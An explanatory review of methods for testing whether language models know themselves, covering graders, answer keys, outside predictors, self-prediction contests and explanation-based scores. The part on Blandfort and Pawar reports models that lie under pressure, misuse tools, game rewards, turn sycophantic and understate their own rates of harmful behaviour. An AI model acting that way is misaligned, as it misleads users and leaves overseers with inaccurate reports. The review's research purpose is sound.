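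They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two markers agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. These are the results for three of the graders when they marked one answer at a time:

| Grader | Could it answer the question? | No solution | Its own solution | Human solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
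| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a solution, the graders did little better than chance on questions they could not answer. The same graders marked the same answers well once they had the human solution, so their poor marking came mostly from a lack of knowledge rather than from the answers being hard for anyone to mark.

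A *solution key*, a correct answer prepared in advance, can make up for that lack. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, often graded better with a key than the much larger GPT-4o did without one. A model can write the key, as long as a human has checked it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five graders reached an average kappa of 0.69 with human solutions, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified solutions and 0.46 without a key.

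An unchecked key can be worse than no key. When the researchers edited the solutions to make them wrong, kappa fell to 0.21, compared with 0.50 when graders were given the solution to an unrelated question. Faulty keys are also common. Of the 40 solutions that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions, 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Even with a correct key, some graders claimed that an answer matched it when it did not.

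Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, make the link between answering and grading look weaker. They had 11 models judge answers from three mostly weaker models on 21 tasks. At first sight the results resemble those of Krumdick and colleagues. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89 out of 100 as a judge on questions it had answered correctly and 33 on the rest. (The score, F1, combines how many correct answers the judge recognises with how often its "correct" verdicts are right.)

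Much of that gap came from the answers the judges were marking. All 11 judges leaned towards "correct". The share of MMLU-Pro answers that Mistral Large 2 accepted, for example, was 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. This bias does little harm on questions that most models get right, and the judge tends to get those questions right too. So Lin and colleagues calculated the partial correlation between answering a question correctly and judging an answer to it correctly, which removes the effect of whether the judged answer was correct. It was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset that they report in the main text, and below 0.5 in all of them.

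The two studies are compatible. The correlations were weak but all positive, and the business questions required long answers with calculations, which are hard to grade without the solution. Knowing the answer helps a model grade but doesn't guarantee that it grades well. Llama 3.1 405B scored only around 60% when judging wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions, even though it had answered those questions correctly itself.

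One remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and then use its own answer as the key. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, this raised the partial correlation between how well models answer and how well they judge by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, it improved marking only for judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly, and the threshold probably differs on other benchmarks. A judge whose own answer is wrong will penalise correct answers. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two answers to questions it could not answer, using its own solutions lowered its kappa from 0.30 to 0.16.

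For the 1,000 factual questions in the example, checked answer keys are more useful than a stronger grader. If the keys are too expensive, the grader should at least be clearly better than the small model at these questions. According to *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

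### What the reference model may see

A grader should see the question, the answer and the key, but not how confident the tested model was. If "I'm certain" makes a grader more likely to accept an answer, its marks will agree with the confidence reports even when those reports are inaccurate. For the same reason, a rater judging how confident an answer sounds should not see the key or the mark. A rater told that an answer is wrong may read more doubt into a hedge than a person would.

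Choosing an outside predictor is harder, because each extra piece of information it receives changes what the comparison measures. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether a tested model's answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were correct. When the predictors saw the question and the full response, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama itself did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's better knowledge of the subjects, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU correctly and Llama answers 78.3%. When the predictors saw only the question, the advantage largely disappeared, with prediction accuracies of 78.2% for Qwen and 77.6% for Llama.

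A reference model that sees the tested model's answer can check it, so its success at predicting whether the answer is correct reflects knowledge of the subject as much as knowledge of the tested model. To find out whether the tested model has special access to itself, the evaluator should have both models predict from the question alone. The reference model can see the answer too if the evaluator only wants the best available warning that an answer is wrong.

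The reference model can also be given a record of how the tested model did on other questions. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models and compared it with versions trained on one model's record. The combined version predicted Llama3.1-8B's correctness with 82.0% accuracy, against 79.2% for a version trained only on Llama3.1-8B's record. It also did slightly better on Phi-3-mini, whose record it had never seen, than a version trained on that record (80.0% against 78.7%). This suggests that much of what a predictor learns from such records applies across models.

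An outsider that is given too few examples of the tested model's behaviour looks weaker than it is. Binder and colleagues, who trained one model on examples of another's behaviour, acknowledge that the outsider might have overtaken the tested model with more training examples. An evaluator can check for this by adding examples until the outsider stops improving.

### Family, cost and version

A grader should come from a different model family than the tested model, and preferably be trained on different data, because related models tend to make the same mistakes and therefore accept them. Self-grading is the extreme case, and the graders in *No Free Labels* accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own.

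Excluding the tested model's close relatives as outside predictors can make the test easier to pass. A close relative may predict the tested model very well just by answering the question itself and assuming that the tested model would say the same. To support the claim that no outsider can predict the tested model as well as it predicts itself, the test must therefore include relatives. But a relative that predicts better than the tested model may be using internal machinery that the two share, which an evaluator might not want to count as an outside view. Running the test both with and without relatives shows how much the result depends on including them.

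Computation matters for graders and raters mainly because it limits how many answers an evaluator can mark. Having an answer key makes it possible to use a small model as the grader. *BERT-as-a-Judge* proposes using an encoder, a model that reads text but doesn't generate it, to decide whether an answer matches the key. Unlike simple text matching, the encoder allows for different wordings, and it avoids most of the computation a large language model would need.

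The claim under test can limit how much computation an outside predictor may use. Song and colleagues' definition of privileged access, for example, only counts outsiders that use no more computation than the tested model. Outsiders that need little computation are therefore especially useful, and they can predict well. The Qwen3-8B predictor was about as accurate at predicting Gemma3-27B's correctness as a Qwen3-32B model that first read five similar examples from the record and then reasoned in writing (83.6% and 83.3%). The smaller model also had the higher AUROC (0.87 against 0.80), and it took about 0.125 seconds per question, compared with 2.6 seconds for the larger one.

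Finally, the reference model should be a frozen version, either a dated release or a set of downloaded weights. Companies update the models behind their product names, so the sensitivity and specificity that an evaluator measured in March may not hold in June. A frozen model's rates may still vary. Jain and colleagues assume that a grader's rates are the same for every model it grades, but admit that they could depend on the difficulty of the problem, the type of error or the model that made it.

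### One model or a panel

The Singapore study also tested whether several graders are better than one. It compared each method's estimate of the share of valid feedback with the experts' figure, and took the largest error among the six models with expert labels. That error was 17.6 percentage points for the worst single grader and 14.8 for a majority vote of all 14 graders.

AICET compares the majority vote's 14.8-point error with a 2.8-point error for a "minority veto", which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 graders reject it. This overstates the veto's advantage, because the 14.8 was measured before the researchers repaired the missing or malformed verdicts, about 9.7% of the total, and the 2.8 was measured afterwards. On the repaired data, the majority vote's error was 4.8 points. The veto is still better, and missing verdicts hardly affect it, but Jain and colleagues needed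 human labels to find that four was the best threshold. In a test on models whose labels were held out, using the unrepaired data, the veto's worst error was 4.4 points.

Neither rule made the panel good at finding errors. Specificity was 19.2% for the majority vote and 30.9% for the veto. All 14 graders missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback, so no voting rule could have caught it.

In the study's most accurate method, Jain and colleagues applied the formula for the share marked correct to all 196 pairs of grader and graded model. They then searched for the sensitivities, specificities and true shares of correct answers that best fitted the results, while keeping them close to the human labels where these existed. With expert labels for five models, the worst error on the sixth was 1.2 points on average. With no human labels, it was 15.8. However, this method corrects only the overall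 share marked correct. A test of metacognition has to match each mark with a confidence report, so the evaluator needs to know which answers are wrong.

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys more elaborate panels, in which models weight each other's scores, discuss a case until they agree, or audit other judges' verdicts. One such system improved on a single judging model by about 8%. According to the survey, the remaining problems include high computing costs and biases that the judges share. With checked keys, one good grader is probably enough, and the money for the other 13 would be better spent on checking more keys. The case for a panel is stronger with raters, because they have no key to consult, and disagreement among them at least shows the evaluator which self-assessments are ambiguous.

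### How strong an outside predictor has to be

A grader that makes many mistakes is of little use whatever the test's outcome. If the tested model beats a weak outside predictor, that is little evidence of special access, but a weak predictor that matches the tested model is enough to defeat the claim, as simple classifiers did in Singh and colleagues' study.

The Qwen3-8B predictor is another example. On MMLU, it predicted Llama3-70B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Llama's own confidence. This comparison favored the predictor, which had been trained for the task, while Llama's confidence came from a model without that training. But the predictor also outperformed a copy of Qwen3-8B that Xiao and colleagues had trained to predict its own correctness, by 0.87 to 0.84.

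Binder and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict each other's behaviour. Llama 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other did. Llama's result is more informative because GPT-4o is the stronger model, so weaker general ability cannot explain why it predicted Llama's behaviour less accurately than Llama did.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used outsiders of about the same size, which keeps computing costs comparable. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations, as it read a question, whether the tested model would answer correctly. The activations came from the tested model itself, from two peers with 7 to 9 billion parameters, or from an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search. On factual questions, the tested models had a small lead over the embedding model. Against the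 best peer, two of the three had no real lead, so an evaluator who had tried only the embedding model would have reached a different conclusion. (A lead did appear on factual questions that only one of the two models answered correctly.)

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a panel of five models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Each panel member saw a tested model's answer to one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and predicted the tested model's answer to a similar case, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The tested model's own explanations helped the panel more than explanations by outside models that had given the same answer, even when the outside models were stronger. In this comparison, none of the outside models or panel members came from the tested model's family.

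Averaging over five predictors keeps any one predictor's quirks from determining the result. Small open models, for instance, were more likely to predict that the tested model would change its answer. The effect of a stronger panel on the score is less clear. Mayne and colleagues note that their predictors were not state of the art, and that better ones might benefit more from the explanations or might predict better without them.

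An evaluator can also compare the tested model with the average of all the other models, but the average is easier to beat than the best outsider. In the earlier example, the tested model scored 48% and the two outsiders scored 32% and 50%. If a third outsider scored 40%, the tested model would be 7 points ahead of the average but still behind the best outsider. To claim that no outsider does as well, an evaluator has to compare the tested model with the best one, as Ashuach and colleagues did. The evaluator should pick the best outsider on one set of questions and make the comparison on another, because the top scorer among many is usually also a little lucky.

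| Choice | Grader | Rater | Outside predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | High specificity on hand-marked answers from the same test | Agreement with human readers about what the wording conveys | To support a claim of self-knowledge, the best available; to defeat one, any that matches the tested model |
| What it sees | Question, answer and a checked key | The self-assessment, with the question if needed | The question and a long record of the tested model's behaviour |
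| What to hide | The tested model's confidence | The key and the mark | The tested model's answer, if the claim is about special access |
| Family | Different from the tested model's | Different from the tested model's | Test with and without relatives |
| Computing cost | Low if there is a key | Low enough to rate every reply, preferably more than once | No more than the tested model's, if the definition sets that limit |
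| One or several | One with a key; a panel with a veto without one | Several, with their disagreements reported | Several, with the best reported as well as the average |
| Version | Frozen; repeat the hand-marked check after any change | Frozen; repeat the comparison with human readers after any change | Frozen, together with the record it learned from |

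## Testing whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider does

With an outside predictor chosen, an evaluator can hold the contest itself. Several recent studies adapt a procedure from Binder and colleagues:

1. Run the tested model on a set of prompts, each in a fresh session, and record its responses.
2. Turn each response into a question about one of its properties. If the model completes "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the question could be what the second character of its response would be, and the right answer is "u".
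3. Train both models on the same questions and answers, or put the same examples in both models' prompts.
4. Test both models on prompts that neither has seen, preferably of a different kind.
5. Compare the two scores with each other, and with the score for always guessing the commonest answer.
6. Swap the roles, so that the outsider becomes the tested model.

The questions concern a property of the model's response because a model asked to predict its whole response could ignore the question and just respond to the prompt. Training the tested model also changes how it behaves, so Binder and colleagues trained it first, recorded the trained version's behaviour and used those records to train the outsider. They think this slightly favours the outsider, because it learns from exactly the behaviour it will have to predict.

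A predictor should at least beat the score it would get by always predicting the most common answer. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, it can predict itself with 80% accuracy by always saying "even". The small model that got 600 of 1,000 questions right would score 60% by predicting success every time. Its confidence reports, treated as predictions, score 76% (480 confident and correct, 280 unsure and wrong), so they contain some information about which answers are correct.

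Suppose the tested model is right about 760 of 1,000 answers and an outsider is right about 740. If their predictions differ on 200 answers, the model must be right about 110 of those and the outsider about 90. Two equally good predictors would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six, so a two-point lead on 1,000 questions doesn't establish that the model predicts itself better.

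### The original experiments

Binder and colleagues trained models on about 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested them on six others. In training, the models completed Wikipedia sentences, continued lists of countries and colours, answered science questions and made choices involving wealth and power. The test datasets included story sentences, lists of animals, MMLU questions and choices about short-term rewards. The models had to predict the same properties of their answers in both sets, so a model that had learned to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions had to predict the second character of the next animal in a list.

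Before training, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 32.6% accuracy, about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training, it reached 49.4%. Part of that rise may come from fewer refusals rather than better self-knowledge, because untrained models refused about half of these hypothetical questions and refusals counted as wrong.

Comparing two models avoids this problem because both were trained on the same examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, reached 31.8%. With the roles swapped, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%. A difference in general ability can't explain why each model predicted itself better than the other did. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, predicted itself only 0.8 points better than another model did. More training data didn't close the gap in predicting Llama.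 In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at this levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

The trained models could also estimate, to some extent, how likely their alternative responses were. Suppose a model is asked for an animal and answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" 70% of the time, and a calibrated model should predict "a" that often. On this task, the average gap between Llama's predictions and its behaviour fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points after training on its own behaviour, but only to 21.3 after training on another model's. The improvement is surprising because the training examples contained only the single most likely response, without probabilities. However, Llama showed no clear advantage in calibration on questions about ethical choices.

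A model might still predict itself well by memorising a description of itself during training. To check, Binder and colleagues further trained the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it responded to prompts. The new training contained no questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where its responses had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. We would expect this if the model works out its response internally when asked about it, and memorisation is a poor explanation for it. However, models lost the ability to predict themselves when the researchers used more of these examples.

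The advantage also disappeared on harder tasks. Most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting whether a film review they wrote would be positive, what they would name a story's main character, or whether they would answer a factual question correctly. After training, Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted this with 76.5% accuracy. The training also didn't consistently help on other tests of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks on which models succeeded have no practical use, since running the prompt is easier.

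### Contests that the tested model did not win

Later researchers held similar contests over other kinds of self-knowledge, and the tested model usually had no lead.

Song and colleagues tested whether models know their sampling temperature. They had four GPT and Gemini models write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. Some prompts asked for a "factual" sentence and some for a "crazy" one. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature.

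In a second experiment, the models judged sentences generated at the extremes of the temperature range. Their accuracy was no better than chance, whether the judge was the model that had just written the sentence, the same model in a new session or a different model. But temperature was a poor choice for testing privileged access, because the software applies it after the network has calculated its word probabilities. The network therefore has no internal record of the setting. The experiment shows that models can seem to report on themselves while only judging the style of a text. It does not settle whether they have access to states that do occur inside the network.

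Predicting correctness is a fairer test, since a model's activations contain some information about whether it knows an answer. Xiao and colleagues ran this test with models from five families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. In two of their comparisons, covering seven tested models, every predictor trained on the same record and saw only the question. The tested model was the best predictor of its own correctness in four cases, by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. An outsider was better in the other three, by 0.6 to 2.5 points. With about 3,500 test questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, so most of these margins could be noise. Models may still have a very small advantage in predicting themselves, but it would be nowhere near Llama's 17-point lead over GPT-4o.

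Without training, some outsiders did much better than the tested model. Qwen3-8B was the best of five predictors for all five tested models. It predicted Mistral-7B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.63 for Mistral's own predictions. Xiao and colleagues found that stronger models were generally better predictors, whichever model they were predicting.

*Would this change your answer?* made the same comparison for predictions about the effects of prompt edits. An AI agent searched the responses of several models for odd behaviour and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such edits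 would change their own behaviour. Training improved the predictions, even on prompts from a new source, but a model trained on the other model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied whether models could predict their own behaviour in areas that worry developers, such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and gaming a task's reward. They ran nine sets of tests on six small and mid-sized models and three much stronger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). The models predicted how often they would behave in a certain way under different conditions, rather than predicting single responses. In the sycophancy test, for example, the models estimated for each of many exam subjects how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

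When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions barely correlated with their behaviour (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.19 when they saw a record of their own behaviour under other conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28. When the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation was 0.24. When the researchers asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you", it was 0.28. The stronger models predicted themselves no more accurately than the smaller ones. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were relying on general ideas about how AI assistants behave.

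### Outsiders that see only the input

Singh and colleagues re-examined two tests in which a model predicts labels that researchers calculated from its activations. They used simple classifiers as the outsiders. In the first test, by Ji-An and colleagues, a model reads sentences about everyday actions, some of them unethical. The researchers sort the sentences into two groups by the model's activations, show the model some labeled examples and ask it to label new sentences. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy is well above chance, which looks like evidence that it can access its own activations.

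But the groups partly reflect the sentences' meaning, which any reader can access. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before using them to find a pattern in the activations, so the groups no longer matched the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level of always guessing the larger group. This drop alone isn't conclusive, because an arbitrary pattern may be hard to learn from a few examples. But for another version of the labels, they trained classifiers on the numerical codes for the input words, before the model had processed them in context. With the same number of examples, these classifiers matched or outperformed the model.

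The second test, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, concerns conflicting beliefs. The researchers take a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France and give it a text in which the capital is Rome. They calculate from the activations how strong each belief is, sort the results into three levels and ask the model to predict the level. Llama 3 70B predicted the level of the original belief correctly 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers given only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 50% and 57% of the time.

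The second comparison was uneven because the classifiers could learn from up to 450 examples and the models had only 30. But a claim of privileged access fails if an outsider can predict the model as well as the model predicts itself. The models may still have used their activations in some other way, but these tests couldn't detect it.

### Explanations that help an observer predict

A tested model can give an outsider information instead of competing with it. Mayne and colleagues had their panel of five predict a tested model's answer to a second case, with and without the model's explanation of its answer to the first. If the explanation reveals what the first answer depended on, predictions made with it should be more accurate.

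They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets covered subjects such as diabetes, income and employees leaving their jobs, and the seventh contained moral dilemmas. In the first six, the second case of each pair was a real entry from the same dataset that differed from the first case in at most two features.

The score is the *normalized simulatability gain*, or NSG:

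NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The predictors were right about Gemma 3 4B 70.4% of the time without explanations and 81.2% of the time with them. In 1,000 predictions, that is 296 errors without explanations and 188 with them:

NSG = (0.812 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) = 0.108 / 0.296 = 0.365

The explanations therefore removed 36.5% of the errors, the highest NSG of any model. The lowest was 11.0%, for Qwen 3 0.6B, whose explanations raised accuracy from 65.7% to 69.5%. Dividing by the error rate can change how models rank. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations raised accuracy slightly more than Gemini 3 Flash's (8.1 points against 7.8), but Flash has the higher NSG (30.8% against 28.4%) because the predictors made fewer errors about it without explanations.

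These averages include misleading explanations. Depending on the model, about 5–15% of explanations misled all five predictors about the second case. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Explanations of moral choices had an average NSG of only 6.0%, and for several models they made predictions worse.

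NSG also depends on which model makes the predictions. Across all tested models, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's prediction accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%. On a smaller sample, they raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%. Stronger predictors can get more right without explanations, so NSG scores from different panels of predictors aren't comparable.

The evidence for self-knowledge comes from comparing the model's explanations with those of outside models, some of them stronger, that had given the same answer. This comparison is needed because any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one that doesn't draw on self-knowledge.

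| Tested models | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another model's | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) In every family, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than another model's did. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time in the job, while Claude's listed several factors, including her low salary and junior position. GPT-5.2 changed its answer for a second employee, who was better educated and had been there longer. All five predictors foresaw this change when they read GPT-5.2's explanation, and none did when they read Claude's.

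The differences are reliable but small. Another model's explanation gave the predictors about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of the benefit is not specific to the tested model.

Some of the remaining tenth may come from written reasoning rather than introspection. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they respond, and they can draw on that text when they explain their answers. The outside model never sees it. Anyone who could read the reasoning might explain the answer equally well, so this advantage would come from a difference in what the two models had read.

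Two checks suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. The Gemma 3 models don't produce such reasoning, and their own explanations still helped more, though Gemma's lead is the smallest and shrinks to 0.8 points when the comparison includes all four sizes. Mayne and colleagues also turned reasoning off in two other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead was 3.4 points without reasoning and between 4.9 and 6.5 with it. GPT-5.2's was 8.9 points without reasoning, with a wide margin of error, and between 4.7 and 6.6 with it. Written reasoning may therefore add to Claude's lead, but both models had a lead without it.

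### Why the results differ

| Study | What the contest was about | Training | What the outsider had | Lead for the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of short responses | Yes | Up to 30,000 examples of the behaviour | 17 points for Llama 70B over GPT-4o |
| Song and colleagues | Sampling temperature | No | The same prompt and sentence | None |
| Xiao and colleagues | Correctness | With and without | The same questions and, in training, the same record | None that was consistent |
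| *Would this change your answer?* | Effects of editing a prompt | Yes | Training on the same behaviour | None |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Rates of behaviour such as sycophancy | Not in the main test | The same record of behaviour | None; the outsider led |
| Singh and colleagues | Labels calculated from activations | Examples only | The input words | None |
| Mayne and colleagues | Explanations of choices | No | The same case and answer | 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG |

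Much of the disagreement probably arises because the models had to predict different things. A model can predict the second character of its response by working out the response and reading off the character, so it needs no outside information. Whether the response is correct also depends on facts about the world. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia can predict that it will answer "Sydney", but it may have no internal sign that this is wrong. An outsider that knows the capital is Canberra, or has seen other models make the same mistake, may do better. Binder and colleagues also draw this distinction, and their models' failure to predict correctness fits the results of Xiao and colleagues.

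Behaviour that takes a long time to unfold is also hard to predict. A model can settle on the first word of a response before it writes anything, but it can't work out a whole film review or a long task in advance. Even predicting its response to "Are you sure?" requires it to work out its answer and then its reaction to being challenged. This would explain why the tested model predicted its short responses better than an outsider did, but not its sycophancy or the other behaviours in *Strangers to Themselves*. This explanation is still a guess, since Binder and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals.

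Differences in training explain less of the disagreement. Untrained models might have self-knowledge that they don't express when asked, so negative results from prompting alone are weaker evidence than they seem. Prompting also introduces a bias. Blandfort and Pawar found that models estimated lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points on average. But Xiao and colleagues trained their models and still found no consistent advantage for self-prediction, and *Would this change your answer?* reports the same result with trained models. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, predictions of that behaviour could improve, but the training also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training.

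The outsiders also had very different amounts of information about the tested model. In the experiments of Binder and colleagues, the outsider had studied thousands of the tested model's responses and still predicted its behavior less accurately than the model itself did. That is fairly strong evidence for some kind of privileged access. The outside models in Mayne and colleagues' comparison had studied nothing about the tested model and only explained why they themselves gave the same answer. An outsider that first read a few hundred of the tested model's decisions might write better explanations, and it would need to gain only a few points to match the tested model.

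Similarity between models is a less interesting explanation for even the strong result. Lindsey describes other researchers' argument that models predict similar models better, and that a model is most similar to itself. Those researchers found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what similarity explains. Lindsey still attributes the lead to privileged access, in the sense that a model can use concepts it has already learned, but does not think the lead shows that the model is aware of its own processing.

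The studies differ in several ways at once, so they can't show which difference matters most. A more direct experiment would train one pair of models on the same factual questions, then have both predict the first word of the tested model's answer and whether that answer is correct. If a model predicts itself by running through its response internally, the tested model should be better than the other model at predicting the first word, but not at predicting correctness.

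## Separating self-knowledge from what is hard for every model

An outside model can predict another model's mistakes without knowing anything about it, because language models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose a reference model answers the 1,000 questions from the earlier example and gets 700 right, while the small model gets 600. Their results might overlap like this:

| | Reference model right | Reference model wrong | Total |
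|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model right | 550 | 50 | 600 |
| Tested model wrong | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Suppose the reference model predicts that the tested model will get a question right exactly when the reference model does. Its predictions will be correct on the 550 questions both models get right and the 250 both get wrong, which is 80% of the total, compared with 76% for the tested model's own confidence reports. If the two models' successes were unrelated, the same rule would be correct 54% of the time.

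The 80% figure depends on the reference model correctly identifying which of its own answers are right. A more realistic reference model might be confident about 80% of its right answers and unsure about 70% of its wrong ones, like the tested model. If its confidence depended only on whether its own answer was right, and it used that confidence to predict the tested model's success, it would be correct 66% of the time. Always predicting success would be correct 60% of the time.

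This overlap can hide self-knowledge, because an outsider with no information about the tested model may score as well as the model does. It can also make a model appear to have self-knowledge that it lacks. A model may report that it is unsure because a question looks obscure, which any reader could notice. The tested model's AUROC of 0.75 could come entirely from such cues.

### How much difficulty models share

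*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) distinguishes confidence, which belongs to one model and one response, from the difficulty of a question, which depends on the population of solvers. *Shared difficulty* is the part of a model's success and failure that is common to all models. Much of it can be predicted from a question's wording. Ashuach and colleagues predicted a model's success from its activations after reducing each question to its names and nouns. On three sets of factual questions, the predictions kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing. On GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they were about as good as guessing.

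Models' stated confidence also follows how hard a question is for models in general. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. One benchmark was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, which the models were not shown. A single scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' yes and no answers on SQuAD. The models mostly agreed on which questions looked hard, but differed in how hard a question had to look before they said no.

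The models were worse at judging which questions were hard. Across all the SQuAD questions, this scale of apparent difficulty correlated at 0.59 with a similar scale computed from the models' successes. On questions that divided the models, the correlation was 0.23.

Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs to see whether the more confident model on a question was also more likely to get it right. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average for SQuAD was 0.04, and even this relationship disappeared among pairs with similar overall accuracy. Comparing models of similar accuracy matters because a weak model that always says no will appear to have self-knowledge when paired with a strong model that always says yes, even though neither model's answer depends on the question.

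The exception was a set of maths problems, where the relationship persisted among equally accurate models. This relationship came from pairs in which only one model had training in step-by-step reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often just solved it. Moran and Whiting don't count this as metacognition, which they define as assessing an ability without using it. The distinction might not matter to someone deciding whether to trust the model.

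Their test is fairly coarse, since each model gave one yes or no per question. But when they asked selected models 20 times per question, in six of seven comparisons the average of all the models' single answers still predicted a model's success better than its own 20 answers did.

### Questions that only one model gets right

To remove the effect of shared difficulty, an evaluator can look only at the *disagreement subset*, the questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. In the example, these are the 50 questions only the tested model gets right and the 150 only the reference model gets right. The rule "it is right when I am right" fails on all 200.

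Ashuach and colleagues used this method to compare classifiers that use a model's own activations with classifiers that use another model's. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. The researchers trained the classifiers on all the questions but scored them on those that one model got right and the other got wrong.

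On all three factual datasets, every model's own activations predicted its success better than the best outsider's did. Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5%, which is easy to misread. It is the share of the distance between the outsider's AUROC and a perfect score that the tested model closes:

share of gap closed = (own AUROC − outsider's AUROC) / (1 − outsider's AUROC)

If the outsider scores 0.50 and the model's own activations score 0.525, the model has closed 5% of the gap. When the researchers added a larger outsider, Qwen3-32B, the three original models' leads ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. The published percentages imply that the models' own AUROCs on these questions were only about 0.50 to 0.57, where 0.50 is equivalent to guessing.

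Treating these leads as self-knowledge faces a serious objection. On the disagreement subset, the reference model is right exactly when the tested model is wrong, so any sign in the reference model's activations that it will succeed predicts that the tested model will fail. Suppose the reference model's confidence predicts its own success with an AUROC of 0.75 on the 200 questions in the example. The same confidence would predict the tested model's success with an AUROC of 0.25. A tested model with no self-knowledge would score 0.50 and appear to have a large lead.

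Ashuach and colleagues knew about the reversal, so they avoided training classifiers on the disagreement subset, where the outsider's classifier could have learned to flip the signal. This precaution is sensible, but it puts the outsider at a disadvantage in the test. They also considered whether the subset might simply contain harder questions, and argued against this on the grounds that the outsiders' scores fell much more than the models' own, but a reversed signal would produce the same pattern.

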